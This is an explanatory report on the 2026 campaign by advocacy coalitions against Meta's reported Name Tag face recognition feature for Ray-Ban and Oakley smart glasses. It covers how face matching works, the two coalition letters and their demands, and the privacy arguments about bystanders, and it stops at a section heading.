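# The 2026 campaign against facial recognition in Meta's smart glasses

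## Meta's glasses, the reported Name Tag plan and how face recognition works

Name Tag is Meta's internal name for a face recognition feature it planned for its Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses. When a wearer looked at someone, the glasses' AI assistant would give that person's name and some information about them. The New York Times reported the plan on 13 February 2026, and two coalitions of advocacy groups soon objected by letter. On 31 March, 64 groups wrote to Meta, its manufacturing partner and US authorities, and on 13 April, 75 groups led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Most of the dispute is about bystanders, meaning people in the camera's view who have not agreed to anything.

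### The glasses

Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. They look much like ordinary glasses, but the frame holds a camera, microphones and small open-ear speakers. The first pair, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021, and its successor, Ray-Ban Meta, in 2023. In 2025 the partners released an updated Ray-Ban Meta, two Oakley models (the HSTN and the Vanguard) and the $800 Meta Ray-Ban Display, their first pair with a screen in the lens, according to Road to VR's *Meta's Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses*. The updated Ray-Ban Meta started at $379, and Meta said its battery lasted up to eight hours with typical use. In June 2026 Meta announced a line under its own name. *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs* (Schoon, 2026) reported a third generation of Ray-Ban Meta and an audio-only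 version in September. The changes to the camera model were mostly cosmetic and the privacy controls stayed the same, according to Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*.

The wearer takes a picture by pressing a button on the arm or saying "Hey Meta, take a photo". Photos and videos stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them to a phone, and the wearer can also stream live to Facebook and Instagram (Fortune, 2026). The assistant, Meta AI, answers spoken questions and can use the camera to do so, for example to translate a menu or work out from a street sign whether parking is legal. Many of these functions depend on a companion phone app, also called Meta AI, which people have downloaded more than 50 million times.

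A white light on the front of the frame is supposed to warn people nearby that the camera is in use. According to Meta (2026), it blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video, and it has no off switch. Since the 2023 model, the camera has shut off when something covers the light. In July 2026 Meta extended this to lights that someone has tampered with or destroyed, after some owners had gone from covering the light with tape to more elaborate ways of disabling it. Critics also complain that some people don't know what the blinking means and that some can't see it well in daylight, according to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

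On most models, the camera can be on while the light is off. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) distinguishes "active capture", in which the wearer takes photos or video to keep or stream, from "AI features", in which the assistant uses the camera to answer a question about the surroundings. The light blinks only for active capture, except on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta, where it is designed to come on whenever the camera does. Meta reasons that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every exchange with the assistant. For the uses without a light, it promises other protections, "like removing key identifiable information". A feature designed to identify the people in view would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

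The glasses have sold far better than most wearable cameras. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) reports that the company sold 2 million Ray-Ban Metas between their 2023 launch and February 2025. The company's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million AI glasses, across all its brands, in 2025 alone.

Market research firms differ on sales in 2026. Omdia counted 3.4 million Meta glasses shipped in the first half of the year, or 81.3% of a world market that had grown by 127% in twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Counterpoint Research had the market growing by 263% and gave Meta 94% of glasses without a display, which made up nearly all shipments, according to Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). Omdia's figures are also hard to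 reconcile with EssilorLuxottica's own. They imply that all makers together shipped fewer than 2 million pairs in the first half of 2025. To match its own figures, EssilorLuxottica would then have had to sell over 5 million in the second half, which would make Meta's 3.4 million a steep fall. Counterpoint instead reports a 22% rise over the same interval for glasses without a display. The firms are probably counting different things. On any of these counts, several million people own smart glasses, and Meta sells most of the pairs.

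### From a face to a name

Face recognition software can check a claimed identity or identify an unknown person. A phone does the first when it compares a face with its owner's before unlocking. Name Tag would do the second, which is harder, by searching a stored set of people, called a gallery, to find which one, if any, the face belongs to.

To identify people in an image, the software first locates their faces, a step called detection. It then rotates and scales each face so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions, and crops away the rest of the picture. Next, a neural network (a program that gets its settings from training on a very large number of photographs) converts the crop into a faceprint, a fixed-length list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. Finally,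 the software measures how far the new faceprint is from each one in the gallery. If the nearest is close enough, it reports a match; otherwise it reports no match.

In June 2026 the technology magazine WIRED found an unreleased face recognition system for Meta's glasses, called NameTag, inside the Meta AI phone app. According to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, the system had one model to detect faces, one to crop them and one to encode them as faceprints. The app would check each new faceprint against a gallery on the wearer's phone and notify the wearer when it found a match. It would also crop and index the faces it failed to recognise and keep them in a folder marked "pending".

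The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, confirmed that the code was there and found that each faceprint was a series of 2,048 numbers. EFF describes the numbers as uniquely representing the positions of a person's facial features, which is a simplification. In a network of this kind, no single number represents a feature such as the width of a nose. Two photographs of the same person also give slightly different lists, so the software has to look for a close match rather than an identical one. EFF also reports that another researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the app's database by hand, and found that the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. The whole process therefore already worked, although Meta had not switched it on for customers.

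"Close" needs a definition. Write the new faceprint as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and the faceprint of person $j$ in the gallery as $g_j = (g_{j,1}, \dots, g_{j,n})$. A common measure is the straight-line distance between them:

$$d(x, g_j) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - g_{j,i})^2}$$

The software finds the person with the smallest distance and reports a match if

$$\min_j \, d(x, g_j) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the system's designers choose. Some systems compare the angle between the two lists instead, but the logic is the same.

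Suppose that faceprints had three numbers instead of 2,048, and that a wearer's gallery held three people:

- Ana: (0.2, 0.9, 0.4)
- Ben: (0.7, 0.1, 0.6)
- Chloe: (0.3, 0.6, 0.8)

The camera captures a face and the network returns (0.3, 0.8, 0.4). The distance to Ana is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²), or about 0.14, compared with 0.83 to Ben and 0.45 to Chloe. With a threshold of 0.30, the software reports Ana, which is correct in this case.

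Now take two harder faces. The first is Ana again, in dim light, and the network returns (0.4, 0.8, 0.5), which lies 0.24 from her stored faceprint. The second belongs to a stranger who is not in the gallery at all. His faceprint is (0.4, 0.6, 0.6), and the nearest entry is Chloe's, at 0.22. What the wearer hears depends on where the designers set the threshold:

| Threshold | Ana in good light (0.14) | Ana in dim light (0.24) | The stranger (0.22 from Chloe) |
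|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | missed | missed | no match, correctly |
| 0.20 | match | missed | no match, correctly |
| 0.23 | match | missed | false match: "Chloe" |
| 0.30 | match | match | false match: "Chloe" |

A false match occurs when the system takes two different people for the same person. A strict threshold avoids false matches but misses people who really are in the gallery, and a loose one does the reverse. No threshold in this example gets all three faces right, because the stranger's face is closer to Chloe's than Ana's face in dim light is to her own gallery photo. Moving the threshold only changes which mistake the system makes, while a better network or a better photograph would separate true matches from false ones more clearly.

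The size of the gallery matters as well. Let $p$ be the chance that the faceprints of two different people fall within the threshold. If a stranger walks past and the software compares his face with $N$ entries, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

on the simplifying assumption that the comparisons are independent. Take a $p$ of one in a million, purely for illustration. With 500 people in the gallery, the chance of a false match for that stranger is about 0.05%. With 10 million it is over 99.99%. That larger number is not an arbitrary one: a licence that Meta acquired for a face recognition prototype supports up to 10 million facial templates, according to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*. A ceiling in a licence is not a plan to fill it, of course. But to run a gallery of that size with the false match risk of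 the small one, the designers would need a $p$ 20,000 times lower. They could get there with a much better network, or with a stricter threshold and more missed matches.

The software has to compute a faceprint for every face it checks, including those of bystanders it will never name, because it needs the faceprint to determine whether a person is in the gallery.

### The report of February 2026

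Five years before the Times article, Facebook shut down a system that recognised people in users' photographs. Meta also considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical difficulties and ethical concerns. The Times article, syndicated in the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), reported that Meta had changed its mind and hoped to release Name Tag as soon as 2026.

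The Times relied on internal documents and on four people involved with the plans, none of whom had permission to speak publicly. The most important document was a May 2025 memo from Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division. It acknowledged that the feature carried "safety and privacy risks" and described a plan to offer it first to attendees of a conference for blind people, which Meta did not do that year. The memo also said that Meta would launch the feature "during a dynamic political environment" in which many civil society groups that the company expected "to attack us" would have "their resources focused on other concerns".

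That passage influenced the tone of what followed more than any other. It is also among the best-documented parts of the story, because the reporters saw it in writing. It is good evidence that people in Reality Labs counted on their critics being busy, but it is harder to tell whether anyone above them agreed. The article does not name the memo's author, and the launch it described had not taken place nine months later.

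The article is less definite about whom the glasses would recognise. Two of the sources said Meta was still exploring this, and the Times gave two options. The glasses could recognise people the wearer already knows because they are connected on a Meta platform, or they could also identify people the wearer may never have met who have a public account on a Meta service such as Instagram.

The two options would use different galleries in the procedure above. The first might hold a few hundred faces for a typical wearer, nearly all of them people who would know the wearer in some way. The second would be enormous, and could include a stranger on a train who had never heard of the wearer. A system searching the second gallery would need a far lower error rate per comparison to be usable.

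Two people familiar with the plans also said that Name Tag would not be a universal face recognition tool that let wearers look up anyone they came across. That would distinguish it from broader tools such as PimEyes, a commercial face search service that two Harvard students combined with Ray-Ban Metas in 2024 to identify strangers on the Boston subway. Under the second option, however, wearers might still be able to identify anyone with a public Instagram account.

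Three of the sources said that Zuckerberg wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from coming rivals, including OpenAI's, and to make the assistant more useful. Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details. It said that it often heard about interest in such a feature, that some similar products were already on the market, and that it was "still thinking through options". It promised "a thoughtful approach if and before we roll anything out".

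The code that WIRED found in June shows that Meta had built a working system, so the sources were right that the project was real. It does not show whose faces would be in the gallery. In a version of the app from May, Meta called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met". That wording suggests a gallery that grows out of the wearer's own encounters, which does not match either of the two options very well. Yet the gallery on the phone could also receive updates from Meta, and WIRED could not establish how the company would create the profiles or how many people they might eventually cover. Meta deleted the code from the app on 5 June, a day after WIRED published its findings, and no customer had ever been able to use the feature.

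### Super sensing

Wearers of the current glasses have to press a button or speak to the assistant to start the camera. Meta has been working on glasses that would remove this step, a project known internally as "super sensing". Three of the people who spoke to the Times described glasses that would run their cameras and sensors continually and keep a record of the wearer's day, much as AI note-takers summarise a video call. Face recognition would be a key part of the project. For instance, the glasses might remind the wearer of a task when a colleague comes into view.

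The Information, a technology news site, had described the project in 2025, before the Times reported on it. UploadVR's *Next-Gen Meta Smart Glasses Set For 2026 Could Recognize Faces* summarizes its story. Meta planned two models for 2026, code-named Aperol and Bellini. Their assistant would be able to watch and listen in the background for hours, compared with about 30 minutes on the glasses of the time, and could remind a wearer who was about to leave without their keys. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing prototypes that would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so the wearer could later ask the assistant about what they had seen or heard. The newspaper also reported that Meta would not store the raw recordings and that the wearer would have no access to them.

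All three news organisations reported doubts inside Meta about the recording light. The Information and the Times wrote that Zuckerberg had questioned whether it should stay on during super sensing, and the Times added that he had raised the possibility of a different signal. The Financial Times reported that executives had discussed leaving the light off, though the plans could still change. Meta told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it does not comment on internal prototypes, and cited its Aria research glasses as an example of technology that helps people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work".

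Continuous sensing would make false matches more likely over the course of a day. One photo every five seconds comes to 5,760 photos in eight hours. Assume the illustrative error rate given earlier, a gallery of 500 people, and a wearer who passes 1,000 strangers in a day. If the wearer uses the glasses to identify one of those strangers, the chance of a false match is 0.05%. If the glasses check all 1,000 automatically, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%, and the software will have computed a faceprint for every stranger.

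## The two letters: who signed them and what they demanded

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, made the first formal objection on 13 February, the day of the Times article. It wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, and to enforcers in the nine states that form the Consortium of Privacy Regulators: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Oregon (EPIC, 2026).

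EPIC sent nearly identical letters to the FTC and Colorado's attorney general, asking them to investigate at once and keep the feature off the market. The letters differ mainly in the laws that EPIC thought Meta would break. EPIC acknowledged that Meta had not yet announced any details. It did not want to wait for them because, by its account, civil society and regulators had taken a decade to make Facebook stop recognising faces in users' photos, which the company began doing in 2010.

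Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that later signed both coalition letters, took a more local approach. Its *Safety Advisory* (2026), published on 26 February, urged family-friendly businesses, schools, hospitals, community centres and places of worship to ban the glasses, post a sign at every entrance and sign a pledge. A shop can do this without waiting for Meta or a regulator. The group called the product "facial recognition glasses", but the glasses on sale could identify people only if someone connected them to separate software, as the two Harvard students had done.

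In March, Democratic senators Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden wrote to Zuckerberg to demand information about the plan, and Markey's office published the letter. The first of the two coalition letters followed at the end of that month.

### The March letter

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, and UltraViolet Action, an arm of the women's rights group UltraViolet, organised the letter of 31 March. Consumer Federation of America's *Meta Rayban Letter* (2026) lists Meta, EssilorLuxottica, the White House, the FTC, the Department of Justice, "several key state Attorneys General" and the leaders of the relevant congressional committees as recipients. It does not specify which states or committees.

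The signatories were a broad mix. The organisers' press release, Consumer Federation of America's *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* (2026), highlights the teachers' union AFT, state groups such as Louisiana Progress, and two well-known consumer organisations, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports. The full list also includes parents' groups (MomsRising, Parents Together), religious and racial justice groups (Muslim Advocates, Black Voters Matter Fund) and reproductive rights groups (Abortion Care Network). A few signatories, such as Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety, work in fields far removed from facial recognition.

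The "64 civil society organizations" include a podcast and two individuals, Leah Juliett and Dr Spring Chenoa Cooper, who both signed as survivors. The PDF that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) released has 65 entries because the National Partnership for Women & Families appears twice.

The letter is a little over 300 words long and makes one demand, that Meta "reverse course". Most of the rest is about the people the feature would endanger and the secret recording that the existing glasses make possible. The groups promised to use "every lever possible" to hold Meta accountable for a "litany of crimes" if it went ahead, but did not name any.

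The March coalition also did not ask the FTC, the Department of Justice or Congress for any action, such as an investigation, a hearing or a bill, which is odd in a letter sent to them. In its February letters, EPIC had cited specific laws and requested specific action, which would have been more useful to a regulator. The coalition probably wanted to show officials how wide the opposition was and to let Meta know that officials had seen it. EPIC, which signed the March letter, hoped that the coalition's efforts would persuade Meta to change course and "spur regulators to action".

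Writing to EssilorLuxottica made sense for a similar reason. It owns Ray-Ban and Oakley, so a scandal over the glasses would hurt brands that are decades older than its work with Meta. But the groups made no separate request of the company either.

### The April letter

The second letter followed 13 days later, on 13 April. The ACLU organised it with two of its affiliates, the ACLU of Massachusetts and the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU). They addressed it to Zuckerberg alone and sent copies to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and Francesco Milleri, EssilorLuxottica's chief executive, but not to any public authority.

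The text that the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published is roughly five times as long as the March letter and has twelve footnotes. Of its 75 signatories, 11 are ACLU bodies, counting the NYCLU. The others include:

- digital rights groups, such as EFF, EPIC and Access Now
- national civil rights organisations, such as the NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights
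- groups that work against domestic violence, such as Jane Doe Inc. and the New York State Coalition Against Domestic Violence
- unions, such as the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and the Boston Teachers Union
- LGBTQ+ groups, such as Equality New Mexico and MassEquality
- groups that campaign on sex work, such as Decrim NY.

Neither this list nor the March list appears to include an organisation of blind people, to whom Meta had planned to offer Name Tag first.

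The groups called on Meta to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" its plans. They then asked it to make six long-term commitments in public:

1. Never release face recognition, whether as Name Tag or in another form, on the glasses or on anything else that Meta makes.
2. Disclose any known cases in which someone used a Meta wearable in stalking, harassment, or domestic or sexual violence, and explain what the company did in response.
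3. Disclose any past or current discussions with law enforcement agencies about government agents using Meta wearables, or about giving agencies data from them. The groups named two agencies in particular, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).
4. Disclose any internal deliberations or plans to engage with such agencies about the wearables.
5. Engage meaningfully with civil society, affected communities and independent privacy experts before deciding to build biometric identification into any consumer device.
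6. Stop opposing privacy laws that would require Meta to get explicit user consent before it collects or processes biometric data, meaning data about the body, such as faceprints.

The first commitment makes no exception for a version that recognises only people who have agreed to be recognised, or for one that Meta offers only to blind wearers. The groups intended this, since earlier in the letter they ruled out design changes, opt-outs and "incremental safeguards" as solutions.

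That makes the fifth commitment puzzling, because if Meta promised never to put face recognition in its wearables, it would have little left to consult anyone about. The fifth may be wider, since "biometric identification" could include recognising people by their voices, and a consumer device need not be a wearable. But it also looks like a fallback. If Meta refused the first commitment but accepted the fifth, the groups would still have a promise that it would consult them before it decided.

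Meta could disclose abuse cases and its dealings with the police without deciding anything about Name Tag, because both concern glasses that people already own. The groups had a particular reason to ask about immigration agencies. They cited a 2025 news report about a CBP agent who wore Meta glasses on an immigration raid in Los Angeles. Of the three disclosures, Meta was least likely to agree to the one about its internal deliberations, which companies seldom publish. The disclosure about abuse might have been the most useful to outsiders, because Meta knows better than anyone else what complaints it has received. But many victims would never find out that someone had used the glasses against them, so a short list from Meta would not show that abuse was rare.

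The sixth commitment refers to "user consent", but the letter is mostly about bystanders, who are not users. A law that required only the wearer's consent would not protect them. The groups presumably meant the consent of anyone whose face the glasses scan. But they also wrote that there is no way to get meaningful consent from everyone affected, so a law requiring it would in practice come close to banning the feature in public places.

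At the end of the letter, the groups asked for a written response. They did not set a deadline.

### "Eyewear, Not Spywear"

The letter was part of a campaign that the ACLU called "Eyewear, Not Spywear". The ACLU also urged consumers to write to Meta. Its national petition, *Tell Meta*, goes to Meta's public policy team and has the slogan "Your glasses shouldn't know our names". The ACLU of Massachusetts has a separate page, *Eyewear, Not Spywear!* (2026), with a message addressed to Zuckerberg.

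Kade Crockford, who directs the technology and justice programme at the ACLU of Massachusetts, launched the consumer campaign with a blog post titled *Mark Zuckerberg has a dystopian vision for a surveillance society*. Crockford (2026) answered the Reality Labs memo by writing, "Well, Mark: It turns out we have time, after all." The post also asked readers to press their state attorneys general to investigate Meta and halt its plans. The April letter had not included an appeal to the authorities.

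The campaign also had a legislative goal in Massachusetts. The state's ACLU affiliate was already working for a privacy bill, the Massachusetts Consumer Data Privacy Act (H.4746), and its campaign page presents the bill as a way for lawmakers to stop Name Tag. This may help explain who signed the April letter. Judging by their names alone, at least 11 of the 75 signatories are Massachusetts groups, including three teachers' unions and the Women's Bar Association of Massachusetts. The organisers probably drew on their existing allies in the state, which is normal for a coalition but makes the list less representative of the country than its length suggests.

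The petition is less accurate than the letter. The ACLU asks readers to imagine a passing stranger learning "everything about you with one glance", including your politics, health concerns and favourite coffee shop, and says this is "exactly what Meta plans to enable". A few lines later it concedes that the details are not yet public. The Times had described a narrower feature, in which the assistant would give a name and some information, and two sources said it would not work on everyone. The ACLU of Massachusetts was more careful. Its page describes a wearer who receives data from Facebook and Instagram and could "potentially" use the person's identity to look up more in other databases. That further search is a real risk, since a name is often enough to find an address or an employer, but the wearer would be the one doing it.

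### How many groups objected

The April letter says it has 75 signatories and lists 75, but press counts vary. Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties* gives "more than 70", as do Crockford and EPIC, which is accurate but imprecise. Common Dreams counts the ACLU and 75 other organisations, or 76 in all. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Warns Meta’s Facial Recognition Plan Could Threaten Civil Liberties* (2026) counts the ACLU and "more than 75" others, or at least 77 in all.

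The higher figures probably come from the ACLU's press release. Its headline refers to the "ACLU and 75 Organizations", but the text below, on the ACLU of Massachusetts site, says that 75 organisations signed. The text is right, because the ACLU is one of the 75. Biometric Update and EPIC also date the March letter to April, which makes the two letters seem closer together than they were.

It is tempting to add 64 and 75 and conclude that 139 groups opposed the feature. But 13 names appear on both lists:

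- California Initiative for Technology and Democracy
- Consumer Federation of America
- EPIC
- Fight for the Future
- Kairos Fellowship
- Mothers Against Media Addiction
- National Organization for Women
- National Partnership for Women & Families
- Open MIC
- Public Citizen
- Sustain SJ
- TechTonic Justice
- VoteAmerica

UltraViolet is a borderline case, since its Action arm signed in March and UltraViolet itself in April. The total then depends on how one treats organisations that belong together:

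| Way of counting | Total |
|---|---|
| Add the two lists | 139 |
| Count the 13 repeated names once | 126 |
| Also count UltraViolet and UltraViolet Action as one | 125 |
| Also count the 11 ACLU bodies as one | 115 |

"Well over 100" is a fair description of the combined opposition, but it isn't a count of independent decisions to object, because some signatories are affiliated with each other. For example, the AFT signed in March and its Massachusetts federation signed in April.

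Both organisers of the March letter also signed in April, if UltraViolet's signature covers its Action arm, but none of the April organisers had signed in March. EFF signed only in April and Consumer Reports only in March. The ACLU seems to have built a second, largely new coalition, which the leaders of the first then joined, and nothing here suggests a split between the two.

### Two kinds of pressure

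The March groups called the plan "creepy", and the April groups described Meta's reported timing of the launch as "vile behavior". The letters differ more in the choices they gave Meta than in tone. In March, Meta could drop the plan or ignore the letter. The April groups made six demands that it could accept or refuse individually, and outsiders could later check whether it had met several of them. For instance, Meta could have published its dealings with ICE without committing to anything else.

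The April groups asked for promises from a company that they said consumers had "no reason to trust". Making the promises public partly resolves this tension, because journalists and campaigners can hold a company to a public promise. Breaking one can also have legal consequences, since the FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers. The March approach does not depend on Meta's word, but it depends on officials choosing to act, and the March groups had not told them what to do.

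No written reply to either letter has turned up from Meta or EssilorLuxottica. Gizmodo's *Calls to Regulate Smart Glasses Are Officially Deafening*, published the week of the March letter, described Meta as silent on the issue. Road to VR noted that neither company at first answered WIRED's request for comment when the April letter came out. Meta later sent WIRED a two-sentence statement, which Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks Its Smart Glasses Could Stalk People in a ‘Thoughtful’ Way* quotes in full. Meta said, "Our competitors offer this type of facial recognition product, we do not," and promised "a very thoughtful approach" if it ever released such a feature, almost repeating its February wording.

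The statement, a comment to a journalist, did not address any of the six commitments, but Meta in effect declined the first by keeping a release open. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a little more after a later WIRED report on the feature. According to Social Media Today, he said that Meta was exploring such features because people regularly expressed interest in them, but that "no final decision has been made", and that any rollout would happen "with full transparency". The groups had asked for more than transparency, because they wanted Meta to consult them before it decided.

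## Why the coalition says no safeguard would be enough

Both coalitions rejected Name Tag outright, and the April groups wrote that their concerns reflected "the fundamental danger of the technology itself". Their letter, which the ACLU of Massachusetts published, scatters the reasons among complaints about Meta's record and warnings about particular groups. In its strongest form, the general argument has five premises:

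1. Bystanders cannot consent to a face scan that they do not notice.
2. A wearer who has a stranger's name can go on to find the stranger's address, job, health and relationships.
3. People rely on being anonymous among strangers when they speak out, worship or get medical care.
4. No setting would give bystanders a real choice, or preserve their anonymity, once millions of people owned glasses that could name others.
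5. A company should not take something this important from people who have not agreed to lose it.

The groups conclude that Meta should not release the feature, whatever its settings.

The claim about settings is the most open to objection. Suppose the glasses recognised only friends who had agreed to be recognised. They would still have to scan a stranger on the bus, without his consent, to find that he was not one of them. But the wearer would not learn his name, so the stranger would lose little of his anonymity. The groups need another reason to rule out this limited version, and the best one available is a prediction that it would not stay limited.

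### Consent to a scan that nobody notices

Few people are sure they would notice the glasses. Security.org's *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) draws on an online survey in July of 1,096 US adults, matched to the population by sex, age and race. Only 20% were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses on someone in public, and 22% were not at all confident. The survey did not test this ability, so the share who could actually recognise the glasses may be higher or lower.

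Wearers don't often tell people that they are recording. The site, which publishes product reviews, also questioned 103 owners, who were not a representative sample. Only 4% said they always told people nearby when recording in public, and 23% said they never did. In *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts*, a 2025 analysis of YouTube videos, one wearer praised the glasses for being "sneaky" and said of a fiancée, "she doesn't even notice". Even a bystander who realised that the camera was on could not tell whether software was also identifying faces.

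*The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2019) goes further and argues that nobody can give valid consent to face surveillance, even when asked, because people cannot judge risks that depend on what others will later do with the data. It also argues that individual decisions do not protect interests that people share. For example, each person who joins a gallery makes the glasses more useful and so probably more common, which affects people who never joined.

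The industry has sometimes agreed that asking everyone for consent would be impractical. In The Atlantic's *Who Owns Your Face?*, Carl Szabo of the trade association NetChoice said that everyone has the right to take photographs in public, and asked whether people who wanted to apply face recognition to a photograph would have to "chase someone down the street" with a form. He infers that the law should not require consent in such cases. The April groups conclude from the same difficulty that the product should not exist. The choice between these conclusions depends on whether people lose anything when a stranger who can already see them also learns who they are.

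### Being seen and being identified

Someone walking through a city has practical anonymity because hardly any of the hundreds of people who can see her could find out who she is without a lot of effort. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "virtual anonymity". *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) takes an example from a detective novel, in which a murder suspect says that hundreds of people saw him jogging in Central Park, yet he has no alibi because none of them noticed him.

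She also imagines a man whom four strangers observe on the same day. One sees what he is wearing, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him march for gay and lesbian rights. Each learns little, but someone who could attach all four observations to one name would learn a good deal. Face recognition makes this possible by giving each observer the man's name, though somebody would still have to pool what different wearers saw.

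Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, prefers the term "obscurity" for what others can see but cannot connect to an identity, and distinguishes it from privacy, which usually concerns what others cannot see. People rely on obscurity all the time. Woodrow Hartzog, the legal scholar who wrote with Selinger, gives the example of complaining about one's boss, which people avoid in a small office but might do in a crowded restaurant (Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?*).

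The standard objection is that people who go out in public have given this information away. Nissenbaum calls it the "knock-down" argument because it has so often ended the discussion. If you walk downtown in a red sweater, you can't expect others to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, and a rule requiring them to would restrict their freedom too much.

Her answer rests on an idea she calls contextual integrity. Every setting has norms, many of them unwritten, about what information people share there and where it may go next. Patients tell doctors about their bodies and borrowers tell banks about their income without objecting because the information fits the setting. People lose privacy when someone moves information where those norms do not allow it, even if the information is not intimate. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum argued that public surveillance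 violates a right to privacy for this reason. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory, says it has since become perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

Name Tag fits the theory closely. Passengers on a train can see each other's faces but do not normally learn each other's names. The glasses would show a wearer on the train names from public Instagram accounts, where names and faces appear together for people who have gone there to look. Nissenbaum observed in 1998 that people may be indignant when a stranger merely asks their name in a public square, and Name Tag would let the stranger learn it without asking.

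She would also say that the knock-down argument is imprecise about what people have agreed to. Supermarket shoppers accept that others will see what is in their trolleys, but they have not agreed to let someone record it, sell it and combine it with other records. In her view, showing something does not mean giving up all control over it. Likewise, a passenger who shows her face has agreed to let people look at it, but not to let them use it as a search term.

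Nissenbaum acknowledged a weakness in the theory. Norms change, and if these norms are only habits, people may get used to glasses that name them and stop objecting. She therefore held that at least some of the norms must protect something valuable in its own right, such as people's ability to decide how much of themselves to show to whom. Contextual integrity also does not support a ban on every version of the feature. At a conference where everyone wears a name badge, glasses that displayed the same names would break no norm. The theory supports rules that vary with the setting, which is less than the April groups wanted.

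With a gallery of public Instagram accounts, any wearer could identify you, and you would know nothing about the wearer. This differs from ordinary recognition in public, which nobody considers a violation, because only a limited number of acquaintances can recognise you and you can usually recognise them too. Kaplan accepts that we cannot reasonably expect people who know us not to notice us, so he writes that any right to obscurity has to be conditional. The comparison with ordinary recognition is much stronger for a gallery of people the wearer has actually met, as the "Connections" wording in Meta's app suggested, because glasses that remind a wearer of a forgotten name mostly restore something he once knew.

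### From a name to an address, a job and a diagnosis

The April groups warned that a stalker or scammer on the subway could learn a fellow passenger's name, address, marital status, workplace, income, hobbies and health information. The best-known test of whether a face can lead to such data appears in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014). Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman tried to identify pseudonymous users of a dating site by comparing their photographs with Facebook profiles from the same city.

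The researchers used a search engine to collect public profile photos, and commercial software found 110,984 faces in them. The software then took about 15 hours to compare these with faces from the dating site, a total of about 500 million pairs. For each dating profile, at least five people judged whether the software's best match showed the same person. At least two-thirds of them thought it did for 369 of the 5,818 profiles (6.3%), and a majority thought so for 610 (10.5%).

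So about one user in ten was probably identifiable. The researchers could not confirm the matches, and the human judges may have accepted some lookalikes. But the team used only one Facebook photo per person and ignored the software's second and third choices, so they may have missed others. Face recognition has improved greatly since then, though the result of a new attempt would also depend on how many photos people still leave public.

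In a later experiment, the same project went beyond names. The team started from participants' faces and tried to predict their Social Security numbers, which American institutions often use to check identity. Acquisti (2012) reported that the team got the first five of the nine digits right for 27% of participants within four attempts.

Finding someone's medical records from a name is much harder than finding their address, but a wearer may not need the records. Someone standing outside an abortion clinic can already guess why many of the visitors are there, and lacks only their names. The same applies to every place that reveals something about the people in it. EPIC's February objection listed protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics. In such places, the feature could expose a person without a data broker or a second search.

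The groups used such cases to argue that everyone is at risk, and not only the groups in most danger. In March they wrote that the plan would harm people whether or not they consented, and whether each was "a public figure or layperson" (Consumer Federation of America). The April letter gives four main examples:

- Critics of a drug, insurance or oil company could identify and harass its executives as they go about their lives.
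- Politicians and their staff could no longer travel in relative anonymity.
- Opponents of abortion or IVF could wait outside a clinic and identify everyone who comes and goes.
- People who work for controversial companies or in controversial fields could no longer speak freely without worrying that strangers were tracking them. This would cover many public employees, such as election officials.

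Some of the examples are stronger than others. Anyone can already recognise a well-known senator, and a determined critic can memorise a chief executive's face from a company website. The feature would make more difference to the senator's staff, a junior manager or a clinic's patients, whose faces nobody has a reason to learn in advance. Including executives and politicians was probably still good tactics, because some of them could stop the product.

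### What bystanders want

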